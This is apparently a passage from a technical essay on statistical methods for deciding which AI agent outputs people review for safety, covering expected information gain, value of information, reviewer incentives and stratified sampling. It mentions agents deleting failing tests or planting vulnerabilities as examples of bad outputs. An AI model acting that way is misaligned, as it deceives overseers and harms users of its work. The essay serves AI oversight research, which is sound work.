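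Neither design accounts for stratum size. The overall failure rate is an average of the stratum failure rates, weighted by size, so a company interested in that rate should use a c-optimal design, which minimises the variance of its estimate.

D-optimality is closely related to EIG. Suppose that the data depend linearly on the unknowns, with normally distributed noise, and that the prior is also normal. The posterior is then normal too, and its covariance matrix is the same whatever the data turn out to be. Since the entropy of a normal distribution depends only on the determinant of its covariance matrix,

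EIG = ½ log₂(det Σ₀ / det Σ₁),

where Σ₀ is the covariance matrix before the data and Σ₁ the one after. Maximising EIG therefore means minimising det Σ₁, which is the Bayesian form of D-optimality. This explains why, in the example, D-optimality and EIG about the separate stratum rates both recommend a nearly even split. The labels there are not normally distributed, but after a hundred or so reviews the beliefs are usually close enough to normal for the result to hold roughly.

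### Language models that choose their own questions

Choudhury and colleagues apply EIG to language models that gather information by asking questions. In their main test, a model plays 20 Questions and must identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing. The unknown is the answer, and the choice is which question to ask next.

At each turn, the model lists possible answers. The method discards those that conflict with earlier replies and gives the rest equal probability. The model then proposes several questions and estimates how likely a "yes" to each would be under each remaining answer. For each question, the method uses these estimates to calculate the entropy of the predicted reply minus its average entropy once the answer is fixed. It asks the question with the largest difference, adds the reply to the record, and repeats the process.

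In an illustration with invented numbers, the model already knows that the person is male and was born in the twentieth century. Its uncertainty about whether he is European has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which would fall to 0.17 if it knew who he was, so the expected information gain (EIG) from asking is 0.80 bits. For whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal, the entropy would fall only from 0.89 to 0.88 bits. The EIG is 0.01 because even someone who knew who he was would have to guess.

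Across six models and three sets of 100 targets, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model for its next question. GPT-4o identified 45% of the celebrities with simple prompting and 86% with BED-LLM. It identified 64% when the method used only the entropy of the reply, without the subtraction, and 50% when it was given the same kinds of candidate questions and picked the one it judged most informative. The calculation therefore contributed a good deal beyond the lists of answers and questions.

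BED-LLM's drawback is that it repeats this calculation at every turn. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to ask informative questions without doing this calculation when it asks them. During training, the model earns one reward for the EIG of its question and another for identifying the target within the next few turns.

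After training, a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded more than twice as often as the original. A model with 14 billion parameters gained only 4.2 and 1.8 percentage points on the two sets tested. The trained models beat a reimplementation of BED-LLM in two of four settings, and BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long to run. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and barely changed for the larger one.

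Hartmann and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two rewards, so EIG's contribution is unclear. The small gains for the larger model suggest that stronger models need less help. Both studies tested models released in 2024, and current ones may ask good questions unaided.

### Choosing which answers people compare

Most work on optimal design for language models concerns preference labels. Developers show people two answers to a prompt and ask which is better, then train a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model's scores for new answers then guide further training of the language model. Human comparisons cost more than generating answers, so it makes sense to select the pairs carefully.

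The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability *p* of preferring the first answer depends on the difference between the two rewards. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, treat the last layer of the reward model as a linear function of a list of features. If *d* is the difference between the two answers' features, written as a column of numbers, the pair adds

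p(1 − p) d dᵀ

to the Fisher information matrix. The first part, p(1 − p), is largest when the choice is hard to predict. Shen and colleagues compare the opposite situation to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which nobody learns much about either player. The second part is large when the answers differ in their features. Maximising the determinant of the total, as D-optimality requires, also favours pairs that differ in ways the earlier pairs did not.

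Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods using three language models and two datasets, one about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness. D-optimal selection gave the best and most stable reward models. The labels came from existing reward models instead of people, so they were probably more consistent than human labels.

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that its method needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on datasets of human preferences. Because the data came from people, this is better evidence than most about how many labels careful selection could save with real raters.

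The largest claimed saving is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). Their system matched the performance of ordinary training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. For each prompt, it generates 16 answers and uses 100 small networks to predict which answer in each pair a person would prefer. It then selects the pair on which the predictions vary most. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the system chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral." over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

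The system also updated the language model continually as labels arrived, whereas ordinary training collected them all first. The tenfold saving combines both changes, so it overstates the saving from selection alone. A reward model simulated the human raters. The researchers also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but they extrapolate this from curves fitted to much less data.

Labeling the most informative pairs can work worse than labeling random ones. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested several rules for choosing pairs, with an AI judge supplying the labels. One rule, InfoMax, picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain under the reward model. Language models trained on its pairs improved by an average of 0.016 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.046 for randomly chosen pairs. Two rules that favor pairs with a large gap in quality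 between the answers produced gains of 0.120 and 0.127. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these two rules gave better results than training on 60,000 random pairs.

This seems to conflict with *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which treats near-ties as the most informative pairs, but the studies have different aims. A near-tie can help determine the reward function precisely, while a clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one gives the language model a less noisy example to learn from. On a test of reward models, InfoMax scored slightly above random selection, though the difference was just below what Melikidze and colleagues consider significant. Reducing uncertainty about rewards may not be the quickest way to improve a language model.

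Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs using a weighted version of A-optimality, which gives more weight to parameter errors that would do more damage to the trained model's behaviour. In a synthetic test, this brought the trained model 4% to 44% closer to the best achievable result than Dope, an earlier method that applies optimal design to learning preferences. They also used it to select pairs from a set of 160,800 that Anthropic had published. GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, preferred the resulting models' answers more often than those of models trained on arbitrary pairs.

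Experimental design can be used to choose reviewers as well as cases. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses D-optimality to jointly choose conversations and the people who label them. A company could similarly send a difficult security transcript to the reviewer most likely to judge it correctly.

### How far the evidence applies to safety review

None of these experiments tests whether EIG is a good way to choose AI outputs for safety review. BED-LLM and its successor choose questions, and the preference studies choose pairs of answers to compare. Shen and colleagues used harmlessness data, but to train a reward model rather than to find or count bad outputs. *Galaxy Zoo* is closer in form because it picks existing items to label one at a time, but those items are galaxies rather than AI outputs. *Risk Is Not Review Value* addresses which AI outputs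 people should review, but it does not rank them by how much people would learn from labelling them.

Another reason to expect smaller gains in safety review is that a label's EIG cannot exceed the label's entropy. A comparison between two equally good answers has an entropy of 1 bit. A label on a random transcript from the example, where 0.47% of cases are bad, has an entropy of only 0.043 bits, and a label in the low-score stratum has 0.011 bits. Reviewers in that stratum will nearly always find what they expected, and no selection rule can change that without another way to tell the cases apart.

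### Computing cost, short-sightedness and redundant batches

EIG can take a lot of computation. In Hartmann and colleagues' version of BED-LLM, the model considers up to 15 questions and 15 possible answers at each turn, which requires up to 225 estimates. Considering 15 possible answers for each of 100,000 transcripts would take 1.5 million estimates before each review. But a company rarely needs to treat every transcript separately, and if it groups them into three strata, it needs only three short calculations. Shen and colleagues' method is also fast because it uses features the model has already computed, and they suggest it could select pairs while a user waits.

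However, greater speed can reduce accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, warns that optimal-design methods often rely on approximations to the reward model that hold only locally. If the current model is far from the truth, the pairs these methods select may not be the most informative.

Another objection is that the usual loop looks only one review ahead. Suppose a company wants to know whether two agents behave alike on a task, and each independently has a 50% chance of behaving badly. Reviewing one agent's transcript gives no information about whether they match, so each review on its own has an EIG of zero. A one-step rule would therefore never start, even though the two reviews together would settle the question and provide 1 bit.

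Huan and colleagues describe methods that plan a whole sequence of experiments and account for what later ones could add, but these methods are much harder to compute. Hartmann and colleagues plan partly ahead, rewarding success up to three questions ahead but calculating EIG for only the first. Looking one step ahead is usually enough for estimating stratum rates, because each label is informative by itself.

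A more common problem is that reviewers work in parallel and need a batch of cases at once. If the company scores every case separately and takes the top 500, it may get 500 cases that would all give it the same information. With a uniform prior, each label from one stratum is worth 0.279 bits by itself, so adding the scores of 500 labels gives 139 bits. Together, the labels are worth only about 3.9 bits, because each one makes the others less informative.

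The remedy is to score the batch as a whole, as *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) sets out to do. D-optimality does this automatically, because the determinant grows little when a new case resembles those already in the batch. Checking every possible batch would take too long, but a company can build a batch one case at a time, each time adding the case that raises the batch's score most. When the unknowns are the stratum rates, this method is guaranteed to capture at least 63% of the information in the best possible batch.

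Smaller batches also help. Shen and colleagues tried sizes from 125 to 1,000 and found that D-optimal selection worked better with smaller batches, because the model could learn from each batch before the next was selected. A company with 500 reviews a week could assign 100 each day and update the model overnight.

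## Reviewing where a label could change a decision

The value of information (VOI) is how much seeing a label before making a decision is expected to improve the result. Unlike expected information gain (EIG), it is positive only if at least one possible verdict would change the decision. If a company would block an output whatever the reviewer found, the review has a VOI of zero, even if its EIG is high.

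Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out the calculation for someone who can gather evidence before choosing an action. The decision-maker lists the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the loss from each action in each state, and a prior probability for each state. Let L(a, θ) be the loss from action *a* when the truth is θ. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is

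EVPI = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − E[minₐ L(a, θ)].

The first term is the expected loss from the best action available now. The second is the average loss of someone who learns the truth before acting and so chooses the best action every time. Decision analysts also call the difference the value of clairvoyance.

A real review yields a label *y*, which may leave some doubt. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is

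EVSI = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − E_y[minₐ E[L(a, θ) | y]].

The decision-maker calculates the second term by taking each possible label in turn, updating the prior, and finding the expected loss of the best action. The average of these losses, weighted by how likely each label is, is the expected loss with the review. EVSI can't exceed EVPI, so Raiffa and Schlaifer use EVPI as an upper limit on what any sample could be worth.

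### One output to release or block

Suppose that releasing a bad output costs 100, blocking a good one costs 1, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. If an output has probability *p* of being bad, releasing it has an expected cost of 100p and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Without a review, the company should release the output if *p* is below 1/101, or about 1%, and block it if *p* is higher. A perfect review would reduce the cost to zero, so it is worth whatever the better action would have cost:

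value of a perfect review = min(100p, 1 − p).

| Probability of being bad | Best action without a review | Value of a perfect review | Entropy of the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1/101 | Either | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 50% | Block | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% | Block | 0.10 | 0.47 |

If a company can review only one of these four outputs, it would pick the one at 90% if it looks for the worst case, the one at 50% if it looks for the most uncertain case, and the one at 1/101 if it uses VOI. The output at 90% is a poor choice because the company would block it even without a review. Reviewing it helps only if it turns out to be good, which has a one in ten chance, and then saves just 1.

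The other two choices would be correct under different assumptions. If both mistakes are equally bad, the value of a review is proportional to min(p, 1 − p), which is highest at p = 50%. If the company releases every unreviewed output, however high its score, a perfect review is worth 100p, so the best case to review is the one with the highest p. Developers who monitor agents after they act are close to this position, because the work is already done and may stand unless a reviewer objects.

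With these costs, if the company can still block the work in each of the 100,000 transcripts, a perfect review is worth 0.80 in the high-score stratum, where 20% of cases are bad, 0.98 in the middle stratum and 0.10 in the low one. All 500 reviews should therefore go to the middle stratum, where they save 490. They would find only about ten bad outputs, which the company would have blocked anyway, so the whole saving comes from releasing good outputs that it would otherwise have blocked.

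With no reviews, the company would block the high and middle strata and release the low one, at an expected cost of 18,620. The 500 reviews reduce that cost by less than 3%.

The value of a review must also exceed its cost. If a perfect review costs 0.5, it is worth doing only when *p* is between 0.5% and 50%.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Suppose instead that the reviewer catches 70% of bad outputs and passes 95% of good ones. When *p* is 1/101, the company does best to follow the verdict. Wrongly flagged good outputs then cost 0.05 on average, and missed bad ones cost 0.30. The expected cost falls from 0.99 to 0.35, so the review is worth about 0.64.

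At other probabilities, the review can lose all its value. If *p* is 50% and the reviewer passes the output, the probability that it is bad falls to 24%. This is still far above 1%, so the company should block the output anyway, and the review is worth nothing. Yet its EIG is 0.37 bits, while the review at *p* = 1/101, which is worth 0.64, has an EIG of only 0.02 bits.

A single review by this person has value only when *p* is between about 0.07% and 3.1%. That rules out the whole high-score stratum:

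| Stratum | Share that is bad | Value of a perfect review | Value of this reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 20% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Middle score | 2% | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Low score | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A second review can help mostly with outputs that the first reviewer passed. Suppose a second reviewer has the same error rates as the first and makes mistakes independently. If the first reviewer flags a middle-score output, the probability that it is bad rises to 22%. A pass from the second reviewer would lower that probability only to about 8%, so the company would block the output whatever the second reviewer decided.

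If the first reviewer passes the output, the probability falls to 0.64% and the company plans to release it. A second reviewer might now catch a costly mistake, and this check is worth 0.40, more than the 0.33 from a first review of another middle-score output. With 500 reviews, the company could check about 258 outputs and get a second review of each one that passed. This would save about 182, compared with 166 from reviewing 500 outputs once each. A third review would be worth only 0.09.

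These figures depend on the two reviewers making different mistakes. If both would miss the same well-hidden vulnerability, the second review adds nothing for that output. A company that pays for second reviews should therefore choose reviewers with different expertise and avoid showing the second reviewer the first one's verdict.

### When one source is better for every decision

A company may also have to choose between reviewers, or between reading a whole transcript and reading a summary. In 1951 David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as good as another, whatever the decision-maker's losses and prior, if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. This means that someone could reproduce the second source's results by adding random noise to the first's, without knowing the truth.

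A summary written only from the transcript is a garbling of it, meaning that it adds no information about the case. A reviewer with unlimited time and perfect judgement can therefore do at least as well with the transcript as with the summary. Real reviewers may still do better with the summary, because it saves time they can spend on other cases.

Most pairs of sources have no such ranking. For example, the lenient reviewer above can't be ranked against a strict one who catches 95% of bad outputs but passes only 70% of good ones, because neither's verdict is a garbled version of the other's. For an output from the middle stratum, the strict reviewer's verdict is worth 0.59 and the lenient one's 0.33, because missed bad outputs do so much harm. For an output from the low stratum, the lenient reviewer's verdict is worth 0.02 and the strict one's is worth nothing, because so many of the strict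 reviewer's flags are false alarms that the company should release the output even after a flag.

EIG can rank these reviewers because it reduces each source to a single number. If one source is better by Blackwell's standard, its EIG is always at least as high. When neither source is better by that standard, EIG still ranks them, but the ranking may be wrong for the decision at hand. In the middle stratum, the lenient reviewer's verdict has a higher EIG than the strict reviewer's (0.041 bits versus 0.027 bits), although the strict verdict is worth more.

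EIG is the value of information when the decision is what probability to give each possible answer and the penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Seeing a label first reduces the expected penalty by exactly that label's EIG. A company deciding whether to release or block outputs faces different penalties.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

So far we have assumed that a reviewer's error rates are fixed, but they depend partly on effort. A reviewer who sees the AI's verdict can accept it without checking it, and this becomes more tempting as the AI improves. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) analyse what it costs to prevent this when the employer cannot observe effort.

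In their model, the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and the reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the reviewer catches the AI's errors with probability *e*, and the effort costs the reviewer e²/2. If the employer pays *R* for each correct answer, effort raises the reviewer's pay only when the AI is wrong, so the reviewer's best choice is e = Rp. At the running example's failure rate of 0.47%, the employer must pay about 170 per correct answer to obtain an effort of 0.8, although that effort costs the reviewer only 0.32.

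Yin and colleagues prove that a more complicated pay scheme doesn't solve the problem if pay still depends only on accuracy. As the AI's error rate approaches zero, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit.

Their remedy is to plant sentinel tasks, for which the employer knows the right answer and deliberately shows the reviewer a wrong one from the AI. The reviewer earns a bonus for each sentinel answered correctly. If a share ρ of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is *b*, the reviewer chooses effort e = ρb, whatever the AI's error rate. With 5% sentinels and a bonus of 16, effort is again 0.8, but the expected bonus is only 0.64 per task.

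Sentinels use up reviews without labelling new cases, so the employer should limit their number. If the employer also pays a flat fee of 1 per task and keeps the bonus at 16, the formula in Yin and colleagues gives an optimal sentinel share of about 6%.

In simulations, Yin and colleagues chose the cases, the share of sentinels and the bonus together. For the same precision, this required a budget about 80% smaller than simpler methods did with survey data, and about 70% smaller with protein data. However, the simulated reviewers followed the assumed effort formula exactly, so the simulations can't show whether real reviewers would. A reviewer who learned to recognise sentinels could check those and neglect everything else.

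A company that applies VOI can also use sentinels to measure how often its reviewers catch planted errors. It needs this rate to calculate the value of their verdicts.

### When human judgement improves on the AI's

The standard theory implies that free information can never make a decision worse on average. The philosopher Skyrms makes explicit two of its assumptions, that the decision-maker is certain they will update correctly on the result and certain they will then choose the best action. In one of his examples, a prisoner has good reason not to want the result of an experiment because he firmly believes that his captor will make him update on the opposite of whatever the experiment finds.

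Reviewers can also break these assumptions in less dramatic ways. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured how people judge statements after seeing an AI's assessment. In the first stage, 1,501 people each classified 30 statements as true or false. For each statement, they saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was true, and they could look up the answer. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

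If the AI gives a probability *x*, following it produces a correct answer with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the share of correct answers when a person sees *x* and decides. The measured value of human judgement is then V(x) − max(x, 1 − x). It can be negative, unlike the value of information for an ideal decision-maker.

When the AI was completely uncertain, people were right 62% of the time, a gain of 12 percentage points. When it gave a probability of 81%, they were right about 79% of the time and would have done better by following it. Human judgement helped only when the AI's probability was between 33% and 69%. Across all statements, the gains and losses almost cancelled out. People who saw the AI's opinion were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time.

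People did worse in the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues then recruited new participants to test the policy that these results suggested. The AI decided the cases where it was confident, and people decided the rest after seeing its probability. This policy got 74.9% of cases right, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case with the AI's help. When the AI's probability was hidden from people, accuracy was almost the same, at 74.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right cases for human review.

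People add less when the AI is more accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, classified 86.4% of statements correctly with web search. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, which would improve accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Most of these statements lie near the edges of the range where people help. The calculation assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. Some of the remaining errors may be due to faulty reference labels. The researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent mistakes and found the label wrong or ambiguous in 12.

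The experiment treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, so the best cases to review are those with about a 50% probability of being bad. A company that considers passing a bad output 100 times as serious as blocking a good one could use the same method, but it would have to measure separately how often people make each mistake. The range where human judgement helps would probably shift to much lower probabilities.

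### Choosing which parts of a case to check

A company can also ask a reviewer to check only part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose that part in scientific peer review. It divides a review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity, and whether the evidence supports the claims. An AI scores every aspect of a paper, and a rule picks a few for a human reviewer to judge. The aim is to minimize the squared error in predicting the average score that the paper's reviewers gave it.

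In the simplest version of the rule, the value of a human judgement on an aspect is

β² × Var(r),

where *r* is the part of the human judgement that the AI's scores cannot predict, and β measures how strongly that part predicts the paper's overall score. An aspect has value only if both factors are above zero. An AI that is always too generous by the same amount leaves nothing for a person to add, because a simple adjustment corrects it. An AI that gives nearly every paper the same score leaves much more.

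Tan and colleagues tested the rule on up to 3,408 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with three AI models. GPT-5-mini was a poor reviewer by itself and recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. A statistical model fitted to its aspect scores predicted a paper's score with an average error of about 0.70 points. Adding human judgements on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, slightly lower than the 0.481 from human judgements on all ten. For the other two AI models, the error with three aspects was within 0.004 and 0.013 of the error with all ten.

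The rule always chose the same three aspects: support for the claims, originality and significance. A conference could therefore ask every reviewer about those three without repeating the calculation for each paper. The calculation was still useful for finding them, since simpler rules did much worse. Asking about two or three random aspects increased the error by 0.08 to 0.17, and asking about the two where the AI and the reviewer seemed most likely to disagree increased it by 0.08 to 0.14. A large disagreement may concern something that hardly affects the overall score.

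Much of this accuracy came from averaging several reviewers. When a single reviewer judged all ten aspects, the error was 0.685 to 0.718. Combining the AI's scores with the same reviewer's judgements on two aspects gave an error of 0.632 to 0.708, so the AI's scores partly made up for one reviewer's inconsistency.

An AI extracted this study's human judgements from existing reviews, so no reviewer answered questions about selected aspects. The scores the method had to predict came from the same reviews, which probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice. In a stricter test, the judgements came from one reviewer and the score from the others. Human judgements on three aspects then closed 89% to 95% of the gap between using the AI alone and adding all ten human judgements. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer must read most of a paper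 to judge any aspect of it.

The rule never chose ethics. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed it, so the human judgement varied little between papers. Such a rule could also miss a serious but rare failure in AI outputs. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always check aspects such as ethics and safety, even if the rule doesn't select them. Adding ethics took one extra question per paper and changed the error by no more than 0.0071.

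### Decisions about a whole model

Labels can also inform a single large decision, such as whether to release a model. Suppose again that the share of bad cases in the low-score stratum is either 0.1% or 1%, with equal prior probability. Releasing the model would gain 10 if the share is 0.1% and lose 30 if it is 1%, while delaying would yield 0. The expected result of release is −10, so without more evidence the company should delay. Perfect information would be worth 5, because there is a 50% chance that it would lead the company to release the model and gain 10.

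Release makes sense only if the probability of the lower share is above 75%. The 100 clean reviews described earlier removed 0.13 bits of uncertainty but raised that probability only to 71%, so the company would still delay. Finding a bad case would have favored delay even more, so the 100 reviews have no value for this decision. If every review finds a good case, the company needs 122 reviews before release becomes the better choice.

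| Reviews of low-score cases | When the company should release | Value of the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Never | 0 |
| 200 | If none is bad | 2.1 |
| 500 | If at most one is bad | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | If the share is 0.1% | 5.0 |

No single review can change the decision, so the company has to estimate the value of the whole sample. Raiffa and Schlaifer do this by comparing samples of different sizes before collecting any data.

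They also give a shortcut for finding the best sample size. If each review costs 0.005, a sample of more than 1,000 would cost more than perfect information is worth, so the company can ignore larger samples. After a sample of 500, only about 1.05 of possible value is left to gain. More than about 209 further reviews would cost more than that, so the limit falls to 709.

The decision also determines which cases are worth reviewing. These reviews all come from the low-score stratum because its rate of bad cases is the only uncertainty that could change the decision. If the company were choosing between two monitors, reviewing cases that only one of them flagged would be more useful.

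### Guessed costs and priors

The obvious objection to VOI is that nobody knows the true cost of releasing a bad output. The guess matters a great deal. Suppose that blocking a good output still costs 1, but the cost of releasing a bad one is 10 or 1,000 instead of 100. The value of a perfect review changes as follows:

| Stratum | Releasing a bad output costs 10 | Costs 100 | Costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
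| High score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Middle score | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Low score | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Each tenfold increase moves the best use of the whole review budget to a different stratum. Confusing 100 with 1,000 would do little harm, because the middle stratum remains almost as good as the low one. But bad outputs also differ in how harmful they are. Deleting a failing test and planting a vulnerability should not count as equally harmful, and the company may not know which the agent has done until someone has read the transcript.

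Raiffa and Schlaifer reply that people who refuse to state their losses and priors still make choices that depend on them, and that these choices are essentially arbitrary. They complain that statisticians treat conventional thresholds such as 0.05 with "superstitious awe" while paying little attention to the consequences of being wrong. A company that reviews only its highest-scoring cases has likewise made an assumption about losses, even if nobody has stated it. Once the company writes down its numbers, others can challenge them, and it can test whether a different guess would change the plan.

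That defence is weaker for priors when failures are rare. Raiffa and Schlaifer stress that whether to sample, and how much, can depend critically on the prior. They compare a uniform prior for a rate with one that puts nearly all its weight close to 0% and 100%. If 500 reviews find three bad cases, the expected rate is 0.80% under the uniform prior and 0.60% under the other, so the choice of prior hardly matters. If they find none, the expected rates are 0.20% and 0.002%, a hundredfold difference. In the low-score stratum of the example, 500 reviews would find no bad cases about 61% of the time.

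VOI also depends on the list of actions. Raiffa and Schlaifer accept that the decision-maker must first choose by intuition which actions deserve consideration. If a company considers only releasing or blocking an output, the calculation omits any value a label would have had by leading it to retrain the model or repair its monitor. The calculation also omits deterrence, since it assumes that the outputs would be the same whether or not anyone reviewed them.

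## Drawing a random sample shaped by automatic scores

Choosing reviews by their effect on a decision requires a prior for how common failures are. Survey statisticians can estimate the failure rate without a prior by drawing cases at random, with a selection probability that they set and record for each case. They can use the scores to set these probabilities, so that people review suspicious cases more often than others. Even if the scores are wrong, the estimate is unbiased (right on average over all the samples they could draw) as long as they know every probability and none is zero.

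### Weighting cases by their selection probability

In 1952 the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard estimator for samples of this kind. Each reviewed case counts as 1/π cases, where π is its selection probability. A case that the rule had a one in ten chance of selecting therefore stands for ten cases. If *y* is 1 for a bad label and 0 for a good one,

estimated number of bad cases = Σ y/π,

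where the sum covers the reviewed cases. Dividing by the total number of cases gives the estimated failure rate.

Suppose a set of cases contains two bad ones, A and B. The rule independently selects A for review with probability 50% and B with probability 10%. If selected, A counts as two bad cases and B counts as ten.

| Bad cases in the sample | Probability | Estimated number of bad cases |
|---|---|---|
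| Neither | 45% | 0 |
| A only | 45% | 2 |
| B only | 5% | 10 |
| Both | 5% | 12 |

The average of these estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 2. But if the rule could never select B, the average would be 1, and no weighting could correct this because B would not appear in any sample. If B's selection probability were only 0.1%, the estimate would still be right on average, but B would count as 1,000 bad cases whenever the rule selected it.

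Some outputs can accidentally have zero probability of being selected. If monitoring covered only three quarters of OpenAI's internal agent traffic, the low end of METR's estimate, a sample drawn from the monitored traffic would provide no information about the other quarter. Reviewers who skip the longest transcripts in their sample create a similar gap, because those transcripts no longer have the selection probability that the company recorded. *Stratified Sampling*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the term "probability sample" only for samples in which the selection probabilities are known.

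The weights also don't correct reviewers' mistakes. The method estimates the share of cases that reviewers would label bad if they checked everything, which may differ from the share that is actually bad.

### Neyman allocation

In stratified sampling, the company decides how many cases to review in each stratum and draws them at random within it. If it reviews n_h of the N_h cases in stratum *h*, each has a selection probability of n_h/N_h. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the failure rate is then the average of the rates observed in the strata, weighted by stratum size. Its variance is approximately

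Σ W_h² σ_h² / n_h,

where W_h is the stratum's share of all cases and σ_h is the standard deviation of a label within it. The square root of this variance is the estimate's standard error.

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the cases. With 500 reviews, that means 5 in the high-score stratum, 45 in the middle one and 450 in the low one. The standard error is 0.29 percentage points, only slightly below the 0.31 from a simple random sample. Proportional allocation removes only the sampling error due to differences between the strata's average rates. In the example, these differences account for 9% of the variance of a label, and the other 91% is within the strata.

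Moving reviews between strata helps more. One extra review in stratum *h* reduces the variance by about W_h²σ_h²/n_h². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the company could improve the estimate by moving a review there. At the best split, the reduction is therefore the same everywhere, so n_h must be proportional to W_hσ_h, or equivalently

n_h = n × N_hσ_h / Σ N_kσ_k,

where *n* is the total number of reviews and the sum covers all the strata. This is Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who proved the result in 1934. *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (2021) also credits Tchuprov, who published it in 1923.

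| Stratum | Cases | Standard deviation of a label | Cases × standard deviation | Reviews | Cases each review stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 1,000 | 0.400 | 400 | 44 | 23 |
| Middle score | 9,000 | 0.140 | 1,260 | 140 | 64 |
| Low score | 90,000 | 0.032 | 2,845 | 316 | 285 |

The standard error falls to about 0.20 points. Proportional allocation would need roughly 1,050 reviews to match it. The high-score stratum has 1% of the cases and gets 9% of the reviews, but most reviews still go to the low-score stratum because it is so large.

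If reviews take longer in some strata, the company should also divide each stratum's share by the square root of the time per review. For example, if high-score transcripts take four times as long to read as the others, the company should halve their share relative to the other strata. The formula seldom gives whole numbers, so people usually round the results. *Neyman Allocation, only exact* (2020) describes an exact solution by Tommy Wright, which uses the same method that divides seats in the House of Representatives among the states, but in practice it makes no real difference compared with rounding.

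The estimate also shows when the score has failed. Suppose again that 1% of low-score transcripts are bad instead of 0.1%. Staff who read only high-score transcripts would not notice. With the Neyman sample, staff would find an average of about three bad cases among the 316 low-score transcripts they review, each representing 285, and the estimated failure rate would average the correct 1.28%. The standard error would rise to about 0.52 points because the company planned the sample for a different rate.

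### When the spread within strata is unknown

Neyman's formula uses the standard deviation of labels in each stratum, which depends on the rates the company is trying to measure. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In the example, the loss of precision is modest. If the company guesses that 0.01% of low-score cases are bad when the true share is 0.1%, it will review 78, 246 and 176 cases in the three strata, and the standard error will be 0.23 points. A guess of 1% also gives a standard error of 0.23 points.

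A compromise halfway between proportional and Neyman allocation gives 0.21. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, an article published by Statistics Canada, proves that changing the mix hardly affects precision near the best compromise.

A pilot sample can give misleading estimates of the standard deviations when failures are rare. A pilot of 33 low-score cases would contain no bad ones about 97% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign no further reviews to the low-score stratum, which has 90% of the cases. The company should set a minimum number of reviews for each stratum, regardless of the pilot results.

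The same problem affects the company's reported margin of error. In about 73% of weeks, the Neyman sample will contain no bad low-score cases. If such a sample has nine bad cases from the high-score stratum and three from the middle one, the estimated failure rate is 0.40%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.13 points. One additional bad case, from the low-score stratum, would raise the estimate to 0.68% and the calculated standard error to 0.31 points. The company will therefore tend to be overconfident in weeks when its estimate is low. Averaging over several weeks helps, as does using a plausible failure rate for the low-score stratum when calculating the standard error.

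### Prediction-powered inference

Stratified sampling uses the scores only to group the cases. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the scores themselves, as predictions of the labels, and corrects them with human reviews. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions and few trusted measurements. To estimate a failure rate, a company would:

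1. Calculate the average score across all cases, treating each score as a probability of being bad.
2. Draw a random sample and have people label it.
3. Subtract each label from the score of the same case and average the differences.
4. Subtract that average from the average score in the first step.

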